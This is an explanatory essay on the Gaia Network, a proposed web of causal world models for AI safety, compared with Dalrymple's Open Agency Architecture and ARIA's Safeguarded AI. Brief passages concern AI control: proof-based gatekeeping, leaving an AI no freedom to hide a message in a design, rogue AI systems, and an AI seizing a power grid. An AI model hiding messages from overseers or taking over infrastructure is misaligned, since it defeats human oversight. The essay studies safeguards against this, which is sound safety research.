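# The Gaia Network: Rafael Kaufmann's proposal for a shared web of world models to make AI safer

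## What the Gaia Network is and the future it describes

The Gaia Network is a proposed open network of computer models, each describing one part of the world, such as a farm or a supply chain, well enough to predict what will happen there. People, organisations and AI systems would query these models before acting. Rafael Kaufmann and Roman Leventov (2023), in *Gaia Network*, define it as an "evolving repository and economy of causal models and real-world data" that would help its users become "incrementally less wrong" about the world and the consequences of their decisions. They propose it as a more practical way to limit the risks of advanced AI than the Open Agency Architecture, David "davidad" Dalrymple's proposal to let AI act only on plans verified against a formal model of the world.

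Kaufmann and Leventov compare the Gaia Network to the World Wide Web. Models would take the place of pages, and links would record how one model relates to another. For example, the model of a field sits inside the model of a farm, the model of one farm is an instance of a model of all farms, and a weather model passes its forecasts to the field and farm models. Just as a Web page has a title, each model would have a context, a machine-readable statement of which real system it describes and which sensors and controls connect it to that system. Anyone could publish a model, as anyone can put up a website, and several models of the same thing could exist side by side. Kaufmann and Leventov contrast this with Wikipedia, whose editors have to settle on one version of the truth. Users would use whichever model had predicted best for them.

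Nobody has built the Gaia Network at scale. In *Gaia Network: An Illustrated Primer*, Kaufmann (2024) describes much of it in the present tense, from a vantage point "a few years from now", but notes in a footnote that no large-scale version exists. His company, Digital Gaia, built a demonstration for farmland in the first half of 2023 that left out some crucial parts of the design. In July 2025, on its ErUM-Data-Hub wiki entry, the Gaia Lab, a related research group, still listed a protocol for communication between models among the things it "will establish".

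### World models, beliefs and free energy

A world model is a description of part of the world that someone can run to predict what will happen. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which presents a framework for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, defines a world model as a description of how an AI system's environment changes, in as much detail as the safety question requires. A world model can therefore be small. Kaufmann's teaching example in the primer is a few lines of code that predict a field's maize yield from the strain planted, the soil and the rainfall.

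The example uses invented data from two harvests on each of four fields. Conventional maize yielded 20 and 18 on Martha's Meadow, which has good soil, and 15 and 12 on Ada's Acres, which has bad soil. A new strain yielded 35 and 41 on a field with good soil, and 33 and 34 on Lee's Lot, which has bad soil. (Kaufmann gives no units.) Suppose Ada wonders what she would have harvested with the new strain. The table doesn't include that yield, because she never planted it. To estimate it, the model has to keep her soil and rain the same and change only the seed. Judging by Lee's Lot, it would probably be in the low thirties. Kaufmann and Leventov want the network above all for causal "what if" questions like this one.

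A program that has only learnt which things go together can get such questions badly wrong. If farmers spread the most fertilizer on their poorest fields, heavy fertilizer use will be associated with low yields in the records, and the program would advise a farmer to stop buying it. A causal model has to represent that poor soil causes both the low yields and the extra fertilizer use. Someone has to supply that structure or find it by experiment, and if they miss a cause (perhaps the people growing the new strain are better farmers), the answer to Ada's question will be wrong too.

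Models on the network would hold a range of possible values for a quantity like the yield gain, with a probability for each, rather than a single number. Such a distribution is usually called a "belief", though the term doesn't imply a mind. Statisticians call it the prior before new data comes in and the posterior afterwards. A plant geneticist might start with a prior that treats any gain from zero to forty units as about equally likely. The new strain averaged 19.5 units more than the conventional maize across the eight harvests, so the posterior would be concentrated around twenty, but it would stay fairly wide because there were only four fields. One study's posterior can serve as the next study's prior. Scientists sometimes do this by hand with numbers from old papers, and the network would do it automatically.

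Free energy is a number that measures how badly a model's current beliefs account for its data, so lower is better. A model that began nearly certain that the two strains were equal would account for the eight harvests very poorly, so its free energy would be high. As its estimate of the gain moved towards twenty, its free energy would fall. The proposal uses that fall as its unit for valuing knowledge. Kaufmann informally explains free energy as the discrepancy between what a model infers and the information available to it. *Free Energy Risk Metrics for Systemically Safe AI* (Walters, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) instead describes a discrepancy between an agent's model and the world. These differ because a model has access to the world only through its data. If a rain gauge reads too high all season, a model can fit the readings well and still be wrong about the field.

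### From collective intelligence to AI safety

Kaufmann and Leventov date the design to 2018. Kaufmann published a book chapter called "Gaianomics, or the self-designing Earth" in 2020. The mathematics first appeared a year later in *An Active Inference Model of Collective Intelligence*, where Kaufmann, Gupta and Taylor (2021) tried to explain how individuals with their own aims come to do well as a group. They used active inference, a theory in which an agent reduces free energy either by revising its beliefs to fit what it senses or by acting to bring what it senses closer to what it wants.

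Their simulation put two agents on a ring of 60 cells. Neither agent knew its position. At each step, an agent could stay put or move one cell, and it picked up a one-bit chemical signal that hinted at its position. One agent had an excellent sensor and the other a nearly useless one. Each had two targets, one shared with its partner and one its own. The researchers ran each of four versions of this world 180 times, from random starting points.

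In the baseline version, the agents ignored each other, and the strong one found a target sooner and more accurately than the weak one. The second version gave the weak agent theory of mind: it could watch its partner move, reason about where the partner was heading, and use that to infer its own position. The weak agent did better, but the group score did not improve. In the third version, the weak agent lost this ability, but both agents dropped their private targets and pursued only the shared one. The group did better, though the weak agent reached its goal more slowly than it had with theory of mind. Only the fourth version, which combined theory of mind with the shared target, clearly improved the results of both the weak agent and the group.

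This is a toy model, and Kaufmann and colleagues treat it as one. They call the results illustrative and say they built the models to generate ideas, not to test hypotheses. They also admit that goal alignment looks artificial, since they produced it by setting a parameter. I would add that the group score rewarded agents for gathering near the food, and agents with no other destination will tend to score well on it. Still, the second version is relevant to the Gaia Network, because a network that only spreads knowledge is more like that version than the fourth. In the second version, better information helped the agent that lacked it but had no measurable benefit for the pair.

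The practical side of the proposal grew out of decision software that Digital Gaia designed from 2022 for agriculture and land restoration projects. In a reply to a reader under the first post, published on LessWrong in December 2023, Kaufmann explained that people running such projects could not credibly prove their environmental benefits to donors or buyers of carbon credits, and that the general proposal is an extrapolation from that problem. He wrote most of the follow-up, the *Illustrated Primer*, and posted it on LessWrong on 18 January 2024. A version with footnotes appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum eight days later. Leventov is a founding member of the Gaia Consortium, the group that formed around the idea, and describes its aim as "civilisational intelligence". In February 2024 Michael Walters, a physicist, joined a research project with Kaufmann and Leventov on how a shared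 causal world model could make AI systems safer. He later wrote the 2025 paper on free energy with Kaufmann.

### Fatima's farm

Digital Gaia's *A planetary AI copilot network to overcome the Metacrisis* gives the fullest picture of the future the Gaia Network is meant to bring about. It is a story, "inspired by a true story", about a farm in Mexico in the mid-2020s.

Fatima leads a community farm. Fertilizer has become hard to get, and maize prices swing too much for the farm to count on an income. She asks Alice, the town's agronomist, for a plan and gives her access to the farm's node on the network. The node is a program that holds the farm's data and a model of the farm that draws on published science and local knowledge. The data includes satellite images, weather data, Fatima's photos and bookkeeping notes, and the community's group chat. Agriculture alone has 600 million nodes, one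 per farm, and they run on the farmers' own phones.

Alice notices that some of the heirloom maize is thriving in nitrogen-poor soil with hardly any fertilizer. The software compares the farm's data with the predictions of every published plant and soil model and generates a hypothesis that the maize has above-ground roots coated in mucus, which contains bacteria that take nitrogen from the air. Scientists had seen this trait in only one other variety. Alice samples the soil, has the maize and the mucus sequenced, and confirms the hypothesis. She and Fatima then work out which other patches would suit the crop.

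The node passes its updated estimates to other nodes and keeps the genetic data private. Within weeks, farmers with similar soil learn of the variety from their own nodes and ask to buy seed. Paula, a plant scientist, has watched confidence in the finding rise across the network. She negotiates permission to test a way of transplanting the mucus to other cereals, and the community gets a share of the rights. Her technique eventually halves the fertilizer used on maize worldwide.

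Digital Gaia gives no calculation for the halving, which is best read as a plot point. Much of the plot would also work without a network, since a competent agronomist with a decent analysis tool could spot an odd patch of maize. The network matters because it lets the software check one farm's data against everybody's models and share the result with strangers who never asked about it. Neither can happen until scientists have put their models into a form the network can use and enormous numbers of farmers have joined.

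Kaufmann's primer gives other examples. The manager of a 30,000-hectare farm in the American Midwest simulates a switch to regenerative methods before risking a harvest on it. The head of a food company queries the models of all its suppliers to decide where to invest against droughts. In these examples, as in Fatima's, the software advises people, who make the decisions. A whitepaper by Kaufmann and the Digital Gaia team allows for a much larger role for these programs, which it calls Ents. They may grow from assistants into economic actors that manage resources and organisations on their own. This part of the vision is relevant to readers interested in the proposal for its safety benefits.

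### The third attractor

Digital Gaia takes its view of where civilisation is heading from Daniel Schmachtenberger, who popularised the word "metacrisis". In his account, new technology and the economic drive for short-term growth feed each other and increase the total risk to humanity. The two likely outcomes are a chaotic breakdown and authoritarian control, which powerful people or states would impose to prevent the breakdown. Schmachtenberger calls these outcomes attractors, a term for states that a system tends to reach from many different starting points, as a marble dropped anywhere in a bowl ends up at the bottom. A third attractor would be a future that is good for everyone and that the world would also tend to settle into.

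Digital Gaia calls the third attractor Gaia. Its optimism draws on Robert Wright's book *Nonzero*, which argues that biological and cultural evolution keep producing larger and more intricate arrangements in which the parties gain by cooperating. The opposing force is called Moloch and refers to situations in which each party does what is sensible for itself and all of them end up worse off, as when herders overgraze a common pasture. The network is meant to shift the balance toward cooperation by letting people at every level see where they could gain from it and secure those gains, with large benefits "within a horizon of years, not decades".

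The proposal relies heavily on this tendency, but Digital Gaia grants that it guarantees nothing in any particular case and that defection is often the rational choice in game theory. In the first post, Kaufmann and Leventov also make the stronger claim that a cooperative world state exists and would sustain itself once reached, but they defer the argument to a longer paper.

The primer is more modest about conflict. In it, Kaufmann writes that the network "doesn't immediately or inherently solve conflicts of power and interests", and hopes instead for a dependable institution through which people can make small advances towards cooperation and keep them. Leventov, answering a sceptical reader in the comments, described Kaufmann as the bolder of the two and claimed only that the project looks very likely to help counteract Moloch. Even with shared models, two farmers on one river could agree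 on every forecast of its flow and both still want the water. The models would be useful for predicting what they would lose in a quarrel, and might help them draft a contract, but the upstream farmer could still refuse to sign. In the 2021 simulation, the two agents' joint result improved only after the researchers changed the agents' goals.

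## How the network is meant to work

Each node on the network is called a Gaia agent. In *Gaia Network*, Kaufmann and Leventov require every agent to have a model, even a trivial one, so a rain gauge could join as a node whose model just passes on the readings. An agent's context identifies the real system and its sensors and controls, and specifies how those sensors and controls connect to the variables in the model. Software computes the agent's identifier from the content of its context, so a different context always produces a different identifier. Some contexts pick out one thing, such as a particular square of land, and others a whole class, such as all farms.

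The Gaia Protocol is the set of operations agents use to interact. An agent can publish its context, model, plans and decisions, search for other models, ask what would probably follow from a plan, and update models it shares with others. Unlike HTTP, the Web's protocol, which carries any content, the Gaia Protocol would require each agent to have a context and a model that supports at least approximate Bayesian inference, the updating of a prior into a posterior. One agent can then use another's output as a claim about the world, provided they agree on what the claim is about.

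### A maize study joins the network

The plant geneticist in the primer has a model with two layers. The lower layer holds facts about her own trial, such as the yield of each field in each season. The upper layer holds more general parameters: the average yield of each strain, the effect of soil, and how much this kind of genetic change raises yield. She and other people can use each other's studies to inform their estimates of these general parameters.

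To connect the model, she adds an annotation that links the gain parameter to an entry in the Gaia Ontology, a shared dictionary of definitions. In Kaufmann's sketch, the entry is the percentage improvement in maize yield from CRISPR, a gene-editing method. The rest of her code stays the same.

The sketch also shows how easily this step can go wrong. Its model adds the gain to the conventional yield, so the gain is in units of yield, and the estimate from the eight harvests is 19.5. The ontology defines the gain as a percentage, which for the same harvests would be 120. The sketch is only pseudocode, but a real study with the same error would send the network a figure about a sixth of the correct one. Kaufmann's answer to mismatches is the "lens" model, which a contributor publishes to translate between two models that define things differently, though someone would first have to notice that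 a lens was needed. A lens could convert units exactly. If one study weighed whole ears and another weighed dry grain, the translation would lose some information, and the lens would account for that loss separately.

Once the parameter is annotated, the engine fetches its pooled distribution and uses that as the prior. Kaufmann calls this a meta-analysis on the fly. It is mainly useful for background assumptions, since a realistic model can have hundreds or thousands of parameters and no one can search the literature for each. For the effect she is actually testing, the geneticist may prefer to start from a vague prior, and she can switch the annotation off to see what her own data contributes.

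A pooled distribution is a "sort of weighted average" of the posteriors from earlier studies. The network averages the numbers that describe those posteriors, such as their means and variances. Suppose it holds two earlier studies of the same kind of edit, which estimated gains of 4 and 12 points, each with a standard deviation (s.d.) of 4. With equal weights, the pooled distribution has a mean of 8 and an s.d. of 4. Other rules would give the same mean but a different width. A mixture of the two distributions would have an s.d. of 5.7, because it includes the disagreement between the studies, while treating them as independent measurements of one quantity would give 2.8. Kaufmann allows for other ways of combining the numbers. The choice matters because a narrower prior takes more data to overturn.

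### What the study sends back

In this example, the geneticist's own trial measures a gain of 14 points, with a standard deviation of 4. The table shows the estimate she reaches using either her own vague prior or the network's prior.

| | Vague prior | Network prior |
|---|---|---|
| Prior mean (s.d.) | 0 (20) | 8 (4) |
| Posterior mean (s.d.) | 13.5 (3.9) | 11 (2.8) |
| Free energy, in nats | 4.17 | 3.21 |

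The vague prior barely affects the result. The network prior and the trial are equally precise, so the posterior is centered halfway between 8 and 14.

She publishes the study by committing it to GitHub, a site for sharing code. The network stores her posterior for each annotated parameter and passes it to other studies of the same parameter, and to more general models that depend on it, such as a forecast of how crop technology will affect global food security. Her harvest records stay with her, but this gives her only partial privacy. Anyone who knows that she started at 8 (s.d. 4) and ended at 11 (s.d. 2.8) can divide the second distribution by the first and recover the trial's result, 14 (s.d. 4). For a trial with many fields, this reveals only a summary, but a farmer with one field might have wanted to keep that summary private. Other users also have to trust a posterior without seeing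 the data behind it, a problem Kaufmann leaves to a later article.

The same division also keeps old evidence from being counted twice. Her posterior already contains the two earlier studies, because she used them as her prior. If another node combines it with the old pool as though the two were separate evidence, it gets 10 (s.d. 2.3), which is too confident. The right answer is still 11 (s.d. 2.8). Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2014) describe this problem in *Expectation propagation as a way of life*, for analyses that split one data set into pieces. If every piece includes the prior, the combined result counts the prior many times. Their method keeps each piece's own evidence separate, combines it with an approximation of everything else, and repeats the process until the answer settles. The Gaia Network would need something similar, or at least a record of which prior each study used.

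According to the 2024 paper *Federated inference and belief sharing*, agents that exchange posteriors move towards a consensus, whereas agents that update on observations separately can keep different beliefs because they started with different priors. Agreement between nodes is therefore much weaker evidence after they share posteriors than before.

Each study would keep an update chain, a record of its successive posteriors that it can add to but not delete from. Updates spread until every node has received them, and the protocol can send small ones in batches. Unlike a blockchain, the network doesn't need all its nodes to agree on one global record at each moment. In Digital Gaia's 2023 whitepaper, Kaufmann and his team describe a database that stores the model, the conditions under which it ran and the resulting beliefs, with cryptographic signatures. An auditor could then rerun a sample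 of the computations to catch false claims about what a model computed, but this wouldn't catch false input data, such as a made-up harvest figure.

Each node infers its own weights for the pooled distribution, and can use a different model of reliability to do so. A simple model adds up how useful a study has been to other nodes. More elaborate ones search for clusters of accounts that vouch for each other, or factor in the publisher's credentials, the study's code and outside checks of the data. Two nodes that have received the same updates can therefore hold different pooled distributions. Kaufmann expects the distributions to converge as evidence about quality builds up, but the primer gives no argument for this.

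### Scoring a belief

Free energy lets a node measure how much the network has helped it. The version that the proposal uses for beliefs is variational free energy:

F(q) = E_q[ln q(x) − ln p(x, o)] = KL(q ‖ p(x | o)) − ln p(o)

Here x is the unknown yield gain, and o is the observed data, the 14 points measured in the trial. q(x) is the node's current belief about the gain. p(x, o) is the model's joint probability for the gain and the data, which equals the prior probability of x multiplied by the probability of measuring 14 points if the true gain were x. E_q is an average over possible gains, weighted by the node's belief in each.

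The right-hand side splits the same number into two parts. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the node's belief is from the exact posterior, p(x | o), and is zero when they match. The other part, −ln p(o), is often called surprise and is large when the data had a low probability under the model in advance. Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The two kinds of free energy and the Bayesian revolution*, explain that the first form is useful in practice because a program can calculate it without the exact posterior, which often takes too much computation to find, and can improve its belief by lowering the number.

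Suppose the geneticist's node has the network prior and isn't updated on the trial, so its belief stays at 8 (s.d. 4). The divergence is then 0.72 nats (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms) and the free energy is 3.93. Updating the belief to 11 (s.d. 2.8) removes the divergence, and the free energy falls to 3.21. This remainder is the surprise, which depends on the model and its prior, so no further change of belief can lower it.

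With the vague prior, the lowest possible free energy is 4.17. The network prior lowers this by 0.96 nats, which is the credit assigned to it. The trial's result is about 2.6 times as probable under the network prior as under the vague one. The comparison is fair because both runs use the same data. Zero free energy has no special meaning for continuous quantities, although Kaufmann informally treats it as the ideal. If the geneticist recorded the gain as 0.14 instead of 14, both free energies would become negative, but the difference would still be 0.96.

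The credit measures how well the imported prior predicted the measurement, which isn't quite the same as how much it improved the answer. If the true gain is 14, the network has moved her estimate 2.5 points further from the truth but still receives 0.96 nats of credit. The network can also lose credit. If the trial had measured 19.5, it would have lost 0.33 nats, because its prior would have predicted that result worse than the vague prior did.

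To divide the credit between the two earlier studies, the whitepaper suggests Shapley values, which average what each contributor adds over every possible order of joining. In the illustration, the study that estimated 12 would receive 1.23 nats and the one that estimated 4 would lose 0.27. The second study might have been sound but run on worse land, in which case a node would need a model of the soil difference to avoid penalising it.

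### Scoring a plan

A farmer choosing what to plant has to compare plans before seeing their results. The proposal compares them using expected free energy, which scores a plan against a set of preferences. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026) defines it as risk plus ambiguity minus novelty, with lower scores being better.

Risk is the divergence between the outcomes the model expects under the plan and the outcomes the user prefers, both written as probability distributions. Suppose Ada, the farmer with the bad soil, wants a yield of around 30 (s.d. 5). If her model predicts 14 (s.d. 4) for conventional maize and 32 (s.d. 6) for the new strain, the risks are 5.16 and 0.12 nats, so the new strain is a much better choice. But a plan with a predicted yield of 46 (s.d. 4) would score exactly as badly as conventional maize, because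 it is just as far from 30. Ada presumably wouldn't mind a yield of 46, so someone has to specify her preferences carefully.

Ambiguity is the uncertainty that would remain about the observations even if the true state of the field and the model's parameters were known. A plan that relies on a noisy soil sensor therefore scores worse. Novelty is how much the plan's results should reveal about the parameters. Planting one trial strip of the new maize scores better on this term because it would show Ada how the strain does on her land. The formula therefore favors experiments as well as good harvests.

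An undated, unfinished working paper on the design defines the value of a piece of information as how much it lowers a node's free energy about the world plus how much it lowers the expected free energy of the node's best plan. The design would also let nodes revise their preferences, favouring those that lead to better scores when pursued. This is odd in a system meant to serve its users, because Ada's node could improve its score by lowering her target to the yield she already gets. The passage breaks off before addressing this problem.

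Decision engines are the software that would do this planning for people, like the farm manager's and food company's tools in the primer. An engine sends a proposed plan to all the relevant nodes, runs it under different assumptions about the climate or the spread of pests, and collects the results. It might then show the food company every investment mix whose shortages couldn't be reduced without raising costs, and let its managers choose. Kaufmann expects most of the demand on the network to come from these engines. He also imagines engines that plan for several parties at once, for example by drafting contracts between the food company and its suppliers. These engines would then join the network as models themselves. He leaves the details of this "delegation economy" to a future paper.

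### From credit to prices and funding

Each receiving node calculates credit for itself, so the credits begin as private records. Kaufmann's simplest use for them is a science prize. An analyst at a foundation would look up how much each study had reduced free energy in the rest of the network and reward the largest contributors. This measures a study's contribution to knowledge, and the primer treats its effect on decisions separately. Most scientists can't work for years in the hope of a prize, so Kaufmann also proposes models of science that would predict where new data or better models would bring the largest reductions. Funders could then pay for that work in advance.

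The working paper sketches how a market might set prices. A node estimates how much one more data point of a given kind, from a given source, would be worth to it on average, and will pay no more than that. The seller sets a minimum, based perhaps on its costs, or gives the data away. They settle on a price in between, and a shared ledger records the payment. If the data turns out to be worth less than expected, the buyer updates its model of that seller's reliability and offers less next time. Models would trade in the same way. A model that fits only one farm would find few buyers, so the authors expect contributors to build models that other farms can use too.

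A reply under *Gaia Network* gives another example. A start-up with a nutrition app wants to sell anonymised data to hedge funds that trade shares in food companies. At present it has to negotiate with each fund separately and guess at a fair price. On the network, it would publish a description of the data, and the network would find buyers and set the price.

Kaufmann and Leventov have not worked out how to turn credits into prices. They say that doing so raises unresolved questions about fungibility, meaning whether a unit of credit from one node can stand in for a unit from another. In the maize example, the credit depends on how vague the geneticist's original prior was. If it had an s.d. of 200 instead of 20, the same network prior would earn 3.01 nats instead of 0.96, although her final estimate would be the same 11 points. A field whose modellers usually start from very vague priors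 would therefore seem to gain a great deal from every study. Kaufmann's stopgap is to rescale the credits within each field, and he says the protocol will eventually need "local exchange rates" that the parties agree on. Even with those, a nat about maize and a nat about a heart drug could be worth very different amounts to the public.

The network's way of handling trust is also unfinished. A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Gaia Network: An Illustrated Primer* asked how the network would keep out bad actors. One of the proposers replied that they had not yet developed the mechanisms for detecting collusion and modelling trust, and called these "a research bet, not a 100% certainty". The primer also assumes models whose parameters have readable names. The inner parts of neural networks mostly lack such names, and the primer leaves those networks to another article.

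### The Fangorn prototype

Digital Gaia's 2023 demonstration ran on Fangorn, a prototype of many of these functions for farming and land restoration. Each Fangorn node represented one polygon of land. It selected a suitable model and data streams for that land, estimated the model's parameters and predicted the land's future state. Where the model allowed, it also recommended actions to improve the land's health. The node then shared its state and parameters with other nodes through links that followed the model hierarchy.

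The main partner was Savimbo, a conservation group that oversees several agroecology projects led by local communities in Colombia. To build the model, the team used ChatGPT with GPT-4 to turn expert interviews, published research and field reports into code for NumPyro, a Python-based language for probabilistic models. The model combined the projects' own reports with public satellite data and produced an assessment of each project's past and expected performance for investors, donors and carbon credit buyers to use.

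Digital Gaia's *GaiaHub*, the public code repository from the same year, has stricter rules about where numbers come from. Contributors should cite a source for every prior, preferably a reference data set, otherwise a published paper, or as a last resort a written statement from an identifiable expert, so a figure that came only from a chatbot wouldn't qualify. The repository had one working test environment, based on data from an indoor hemp farm in Virginia, and listed outdoor and agroforestry versions as planned.

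Digital Gaia ran short of money before it could make Fangorn ready for general use. Kaufmann later wrote that the pilot had worked well and that its users kept asking for a finished version, but that the team had not fully implemented or validated the economics based on free energy or the trust models. He considered neither crucial for a small, controlled pilot. Both would matter a great deal at a larger scale, because the Colombian assessments were meant to inform the funding of projects that supplied some of the data.

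## How it differs from the Open Agency Architecture, and whether people would join

Dalrymple proposed the Open Agency Architecture in December 2022 as a way to build an AI system that would end the "acute risk period" without creating catastrophic risks of its own. The acute risk period is the time when someone could build an AI system powerful enough to cause a catastrophe and the world has no reliable defence. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022) describes a stopgap meant to prevent disaster while people work on the harder problem of giving AI good values in general.

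### Dalrymple's plan

The Open Agency Architecture separates three jobs: describing the world and what people want from it, planning, and acting. AI services called modellers would write a formal model of the world in a language precise enough for a computer to check proofs about the model, and human experts would review their work. Other AI services, called elicitors, would help people state in the same language which outcomes they want and which they won't accept.

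A training program would then search inside the model for a policy (a rule for choosing actions), and a model checker would try to prove that the policy stays within the agreed limits. Several policies might pass, each better for some people than for others, so a bargaining program would pick one. The people involved would then decide whether to deploy it. Once deployed, the policy would hand narrow tasks to smaller AI systems with short time limits.

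Dalrymple wanted limits that rule out the worst outcomes without capturing all of ethics. In his analogy, reported by Kolly and Segerie in *Davidad’s Bold Plan for Alignment* (2023), you can protect someone's hearing by keeping the sound below 80 decibels, even if you know nothing about music. One type of limit he favoured would forbid the AI from crossing certain boundaries, such as the one around a person's body. That limit would cover deaths from violence and pandemics but probably not from cancer, which develops inside the body.

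The proof also has to hold where scientists disagree about the right model. Dalrymple would use infra-Bayesianism for this, which works with a whole set of probability distributions. Suppose an AI system proposes a new way to run a dam. One model puts the probability of a flood at 0.1%, and another puts it at 3%. Someone who gives the first model a weight of 90% gets an average of 0.39%, so the proposal passes a limit of 1%. Dalrymple's checker would instead require every model m in the set C to pass:

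max over m in C of P_m(harm | policy) ≤ ε

Here ε is the agreed limit. The worst model gives 3%, so the proposal fails. This rule protects people against trusting the wrong model, but it also blocks some safe plans, and one extreme enough model in the set would block nearly all of them. A commenter on Dalrymple's post argued that much of the difficulty is finding a set that is neither too wide nor too narrow, and that a toy example should be possible if the idea works. The commenter reported that Dalrymple agreed.

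Dalrymple expected that if any of the plan's main assumptions were false, people would find out before deployment, and the attempt would be "a flop rather than a catastrophe". Kolly and Segerie thought the world model would be one of the most ambitious scientific projects in history. Dalrymple agreed that it would be among the largest, but expected it to cost less than the Large Hadron Collider.

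### Where the plan stands in 2026

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, with Dalrymple as lead author, turned the approach into a general framework with three parts: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that checks the AI system against both. Dalrymple also set up Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA, a British government agency that funds high-risk research. In March 2024 he marked the 2022 post as largely outdated and said he no longer used the name "OAA", though he still considered Safeguarded AI an open agency architecture. Kaufmann and Leventov were therefore comparing their network with a plan that was already changing.

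Ammann describes how the programme's aims have changed in its revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026). The programme originally set out to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical safety guarantees, and so to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers. AI then improved faster than the team expected. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he had cancelled the strand that would have trained specialised AI systems to use the programme's tools, because he now expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of those abilities anyway. ARIA moved the strand's £18 million to the tools themselves. International agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the programme, which ends in late 2027, now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

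Nora Ammann now directs the programme, and Dalrymple is its technical adviser. He started his own alignment initiative in April 2026, according to the Center for Humane Technology. In a July 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, *Alignment with Awakening*, he said that the international coordination his plan assumed was no longer feasible. He mainly blamed China's effort to make its own advanced chips, which gives each side a reason to keep racing.

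Dalrymple still thinks the technical part could work. For example, an AI system in a sealed environment might have to design a protective mask of a given cost, weight and efficiency, and prove that no other design was as good. About fifty tie-breaking criteria would leave it no freedom to hide a message in the design. He estimates that tasks people could specify this tightly produce 5–12% of GDP. He now expects rogue AI systems to exist alongside many well-behaved ones, and hopes the well-behaved ones will use proofs to trust each other and form a defensive coalition. He puts the chance of doom below 5%, down from 70-something percent in 2022.

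### Many small loops or one large one

Kaufmann and Leventov share most of Dalrymple's original aims. In *Gaia Network*, they agree that the main problem is getting safely through the acute risk period, and that this doesn't require an AI system that shares all human values. Both plans express preferences as statements about the world, such as "the aquifer stays above this level", instead of as a reward score for an AI system. Kaufmann and Leventov expect people to find such statements easier to negotiate over. Dalrymple gave feedback on a draft of their post. LessWrong's wiki page *Open Agency Architecture*, which Leventov helped edit, describes the Gaia Network as a variant of an open agency architecture that doesn't directly descend from Dalrymple's.

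Kaufmann and Leventov's main structural objection is that Dalrymple puts modelling and acting at opposite ends of one enormous process. On the Gaia Network, a single agent would observe a farm, update its model, and recommend or take actions. They argue that this makes models harder to fool because the agent can quickly check them against what happens. If a model overestimates the maize yield, the next harvest will show it. They call this "epistemic skin in the game".

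That works for things that happen often. A model that is badly wrong about a once-in-a-century flood can look accurate for decades, and so can a model of what an AI system would do with its first chance to take over a power grid. In those cases the first test may be the disaster itself, so it makes sense to finish checking the model before anyone acts, as Dalrymple proposed.

The Open Agency Architecture's separation of the model from the planner also protects the model from people with a stake in the result. The planner would learn about the world only through a formal model that other people had reviewed. On the Gaia Network, whoever runs an agent also maintains the model that others use to judge its actions. A landowner who sells carbon credits would have a reason to keep an optimistic model of the soil. Other nodes could rate that model lower, but only if they had their own evidence about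 the land.

The two designs would work more similarly than this objection implies. Dalrymple's top-level policy would delegate to many local controllers with their own sensors, and Ammann's programme would include monitors that check incoming observations against the model. The Gaia Network would go further by routinely letting each local observation change the shared model. This is useful for a farmer but riskier when the model is used for a safety check.

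### How much to formalise

Kaufmann and Leventov would relax even the network's requirement of approximate Bayesian inference and accept any model that can score how well it accounts for its data. They are open to infra-Bayesian models once the software exists, and say the network could eventually become as strict as Dalrymple's plan. Until then, they argue, an imperfect network would be far better than current risk assessment, in which agencies and companies keep their analyses to themselves.

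In 2023 strictness looked very hard to achieve. Kolly and Segerie knew of no infra-Bayesian simulations. They also reported that Vanessa Kosoy, one of the developers of infra-Bayesianism, had claimed that only three people fully understood the main series of posts on it.

AI has since made much of the work easier. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a job estimated to take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. AI systems now also write machine-checked proofs of difficult mathematics. Verified software depends on such proofs too. One example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which held up when a team of testers attacked real systems that used it, including a helicopter. Engineers had mostly kept verified software small because proofs for larger systems took too much effort, and Ammann expects AI to change that.

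Kaufmann and Leventov's claim that formalisation is too demanding is therefore much weaker for writing models and proofs, but it holds up better for checking whether a model is true. A mathematical theorem states everything its proof depends on, but a formal model of Fatima's maize could leave out the bacteria on the roots, and a flawless proof about that model would be a poor guide to her field. Ammann expects human effort to concentrate on checking specifications and assumptions. Dalrymple said in the interview that auditing a formal version of our scientific knowledge could take many thousands or hundreds of thousands of scientists, even with AI assistance. For climate, ecology and epidemiology, which are close to the Gaia Network's own subject areas, Ammann suggests the programme may have to check models for consistency instead of correctness.

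AI also reduces the work needed to build the Gaia Network. It could annotate old studies, write the lenses that translate between models and draft a first model of each farm, as ChatGPT did for the Fangorn prototype. Leventov acknowledged in January 2024 that neither plan was feasible unless AI did most of the technical work, but he thought Dalrymple's relied on it more heavily. If so, easier formalisation has helped Dalrymple's plan more, and the Gaia Network has lost some of its advantage. Most of the Gaia Network's remaining work is persuading strangers to contribute data and trust each other's results, which better programming does little to make easier.

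The designs themselves have also become somewhat more alike. Ammann wants a common framework for ordinary Bayesian uncertainty and Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can assign a probability. The Gaia Network was also never the only design with an incremental route. *Roadmap for a collaborative prototype of an Open Agency Architecture* (2023), by Turan, Collins and colleagues including Dalrymple, proposed starting with tools for decisions such as participatory budgeting and energy allocation. In the simplest version of these tools, the "world model" was a council of experts who wrote down what they expected each option to do. Kaufmann and Leventov said that this roadmap made the plan less demanding at the outset, "but only a little". That seems unfair to the first stage, which needed no formal world model.

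Safeguarded AI has done similar work in industry. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page, a team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their processes. This is quite similar to Kaufmann's food company example. But ARIA has dropped its planned second call for such physical applications, so the programme has moved away from the uses that most resembled the Gaia Network's.

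### Existing institutions or new ones

Kaufmann and Leventov's best argument is political. They ask who would train and deploy the AI systems that carry out Dalrymple's plan, what legal status those systems would have, and whether ordinary companies would still make decisions below some level or the whole economy would be planned. They also doubt that scientists could build the world model through a collaboration like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, because the collaboration would have to be about a thousand times larger than CERN.

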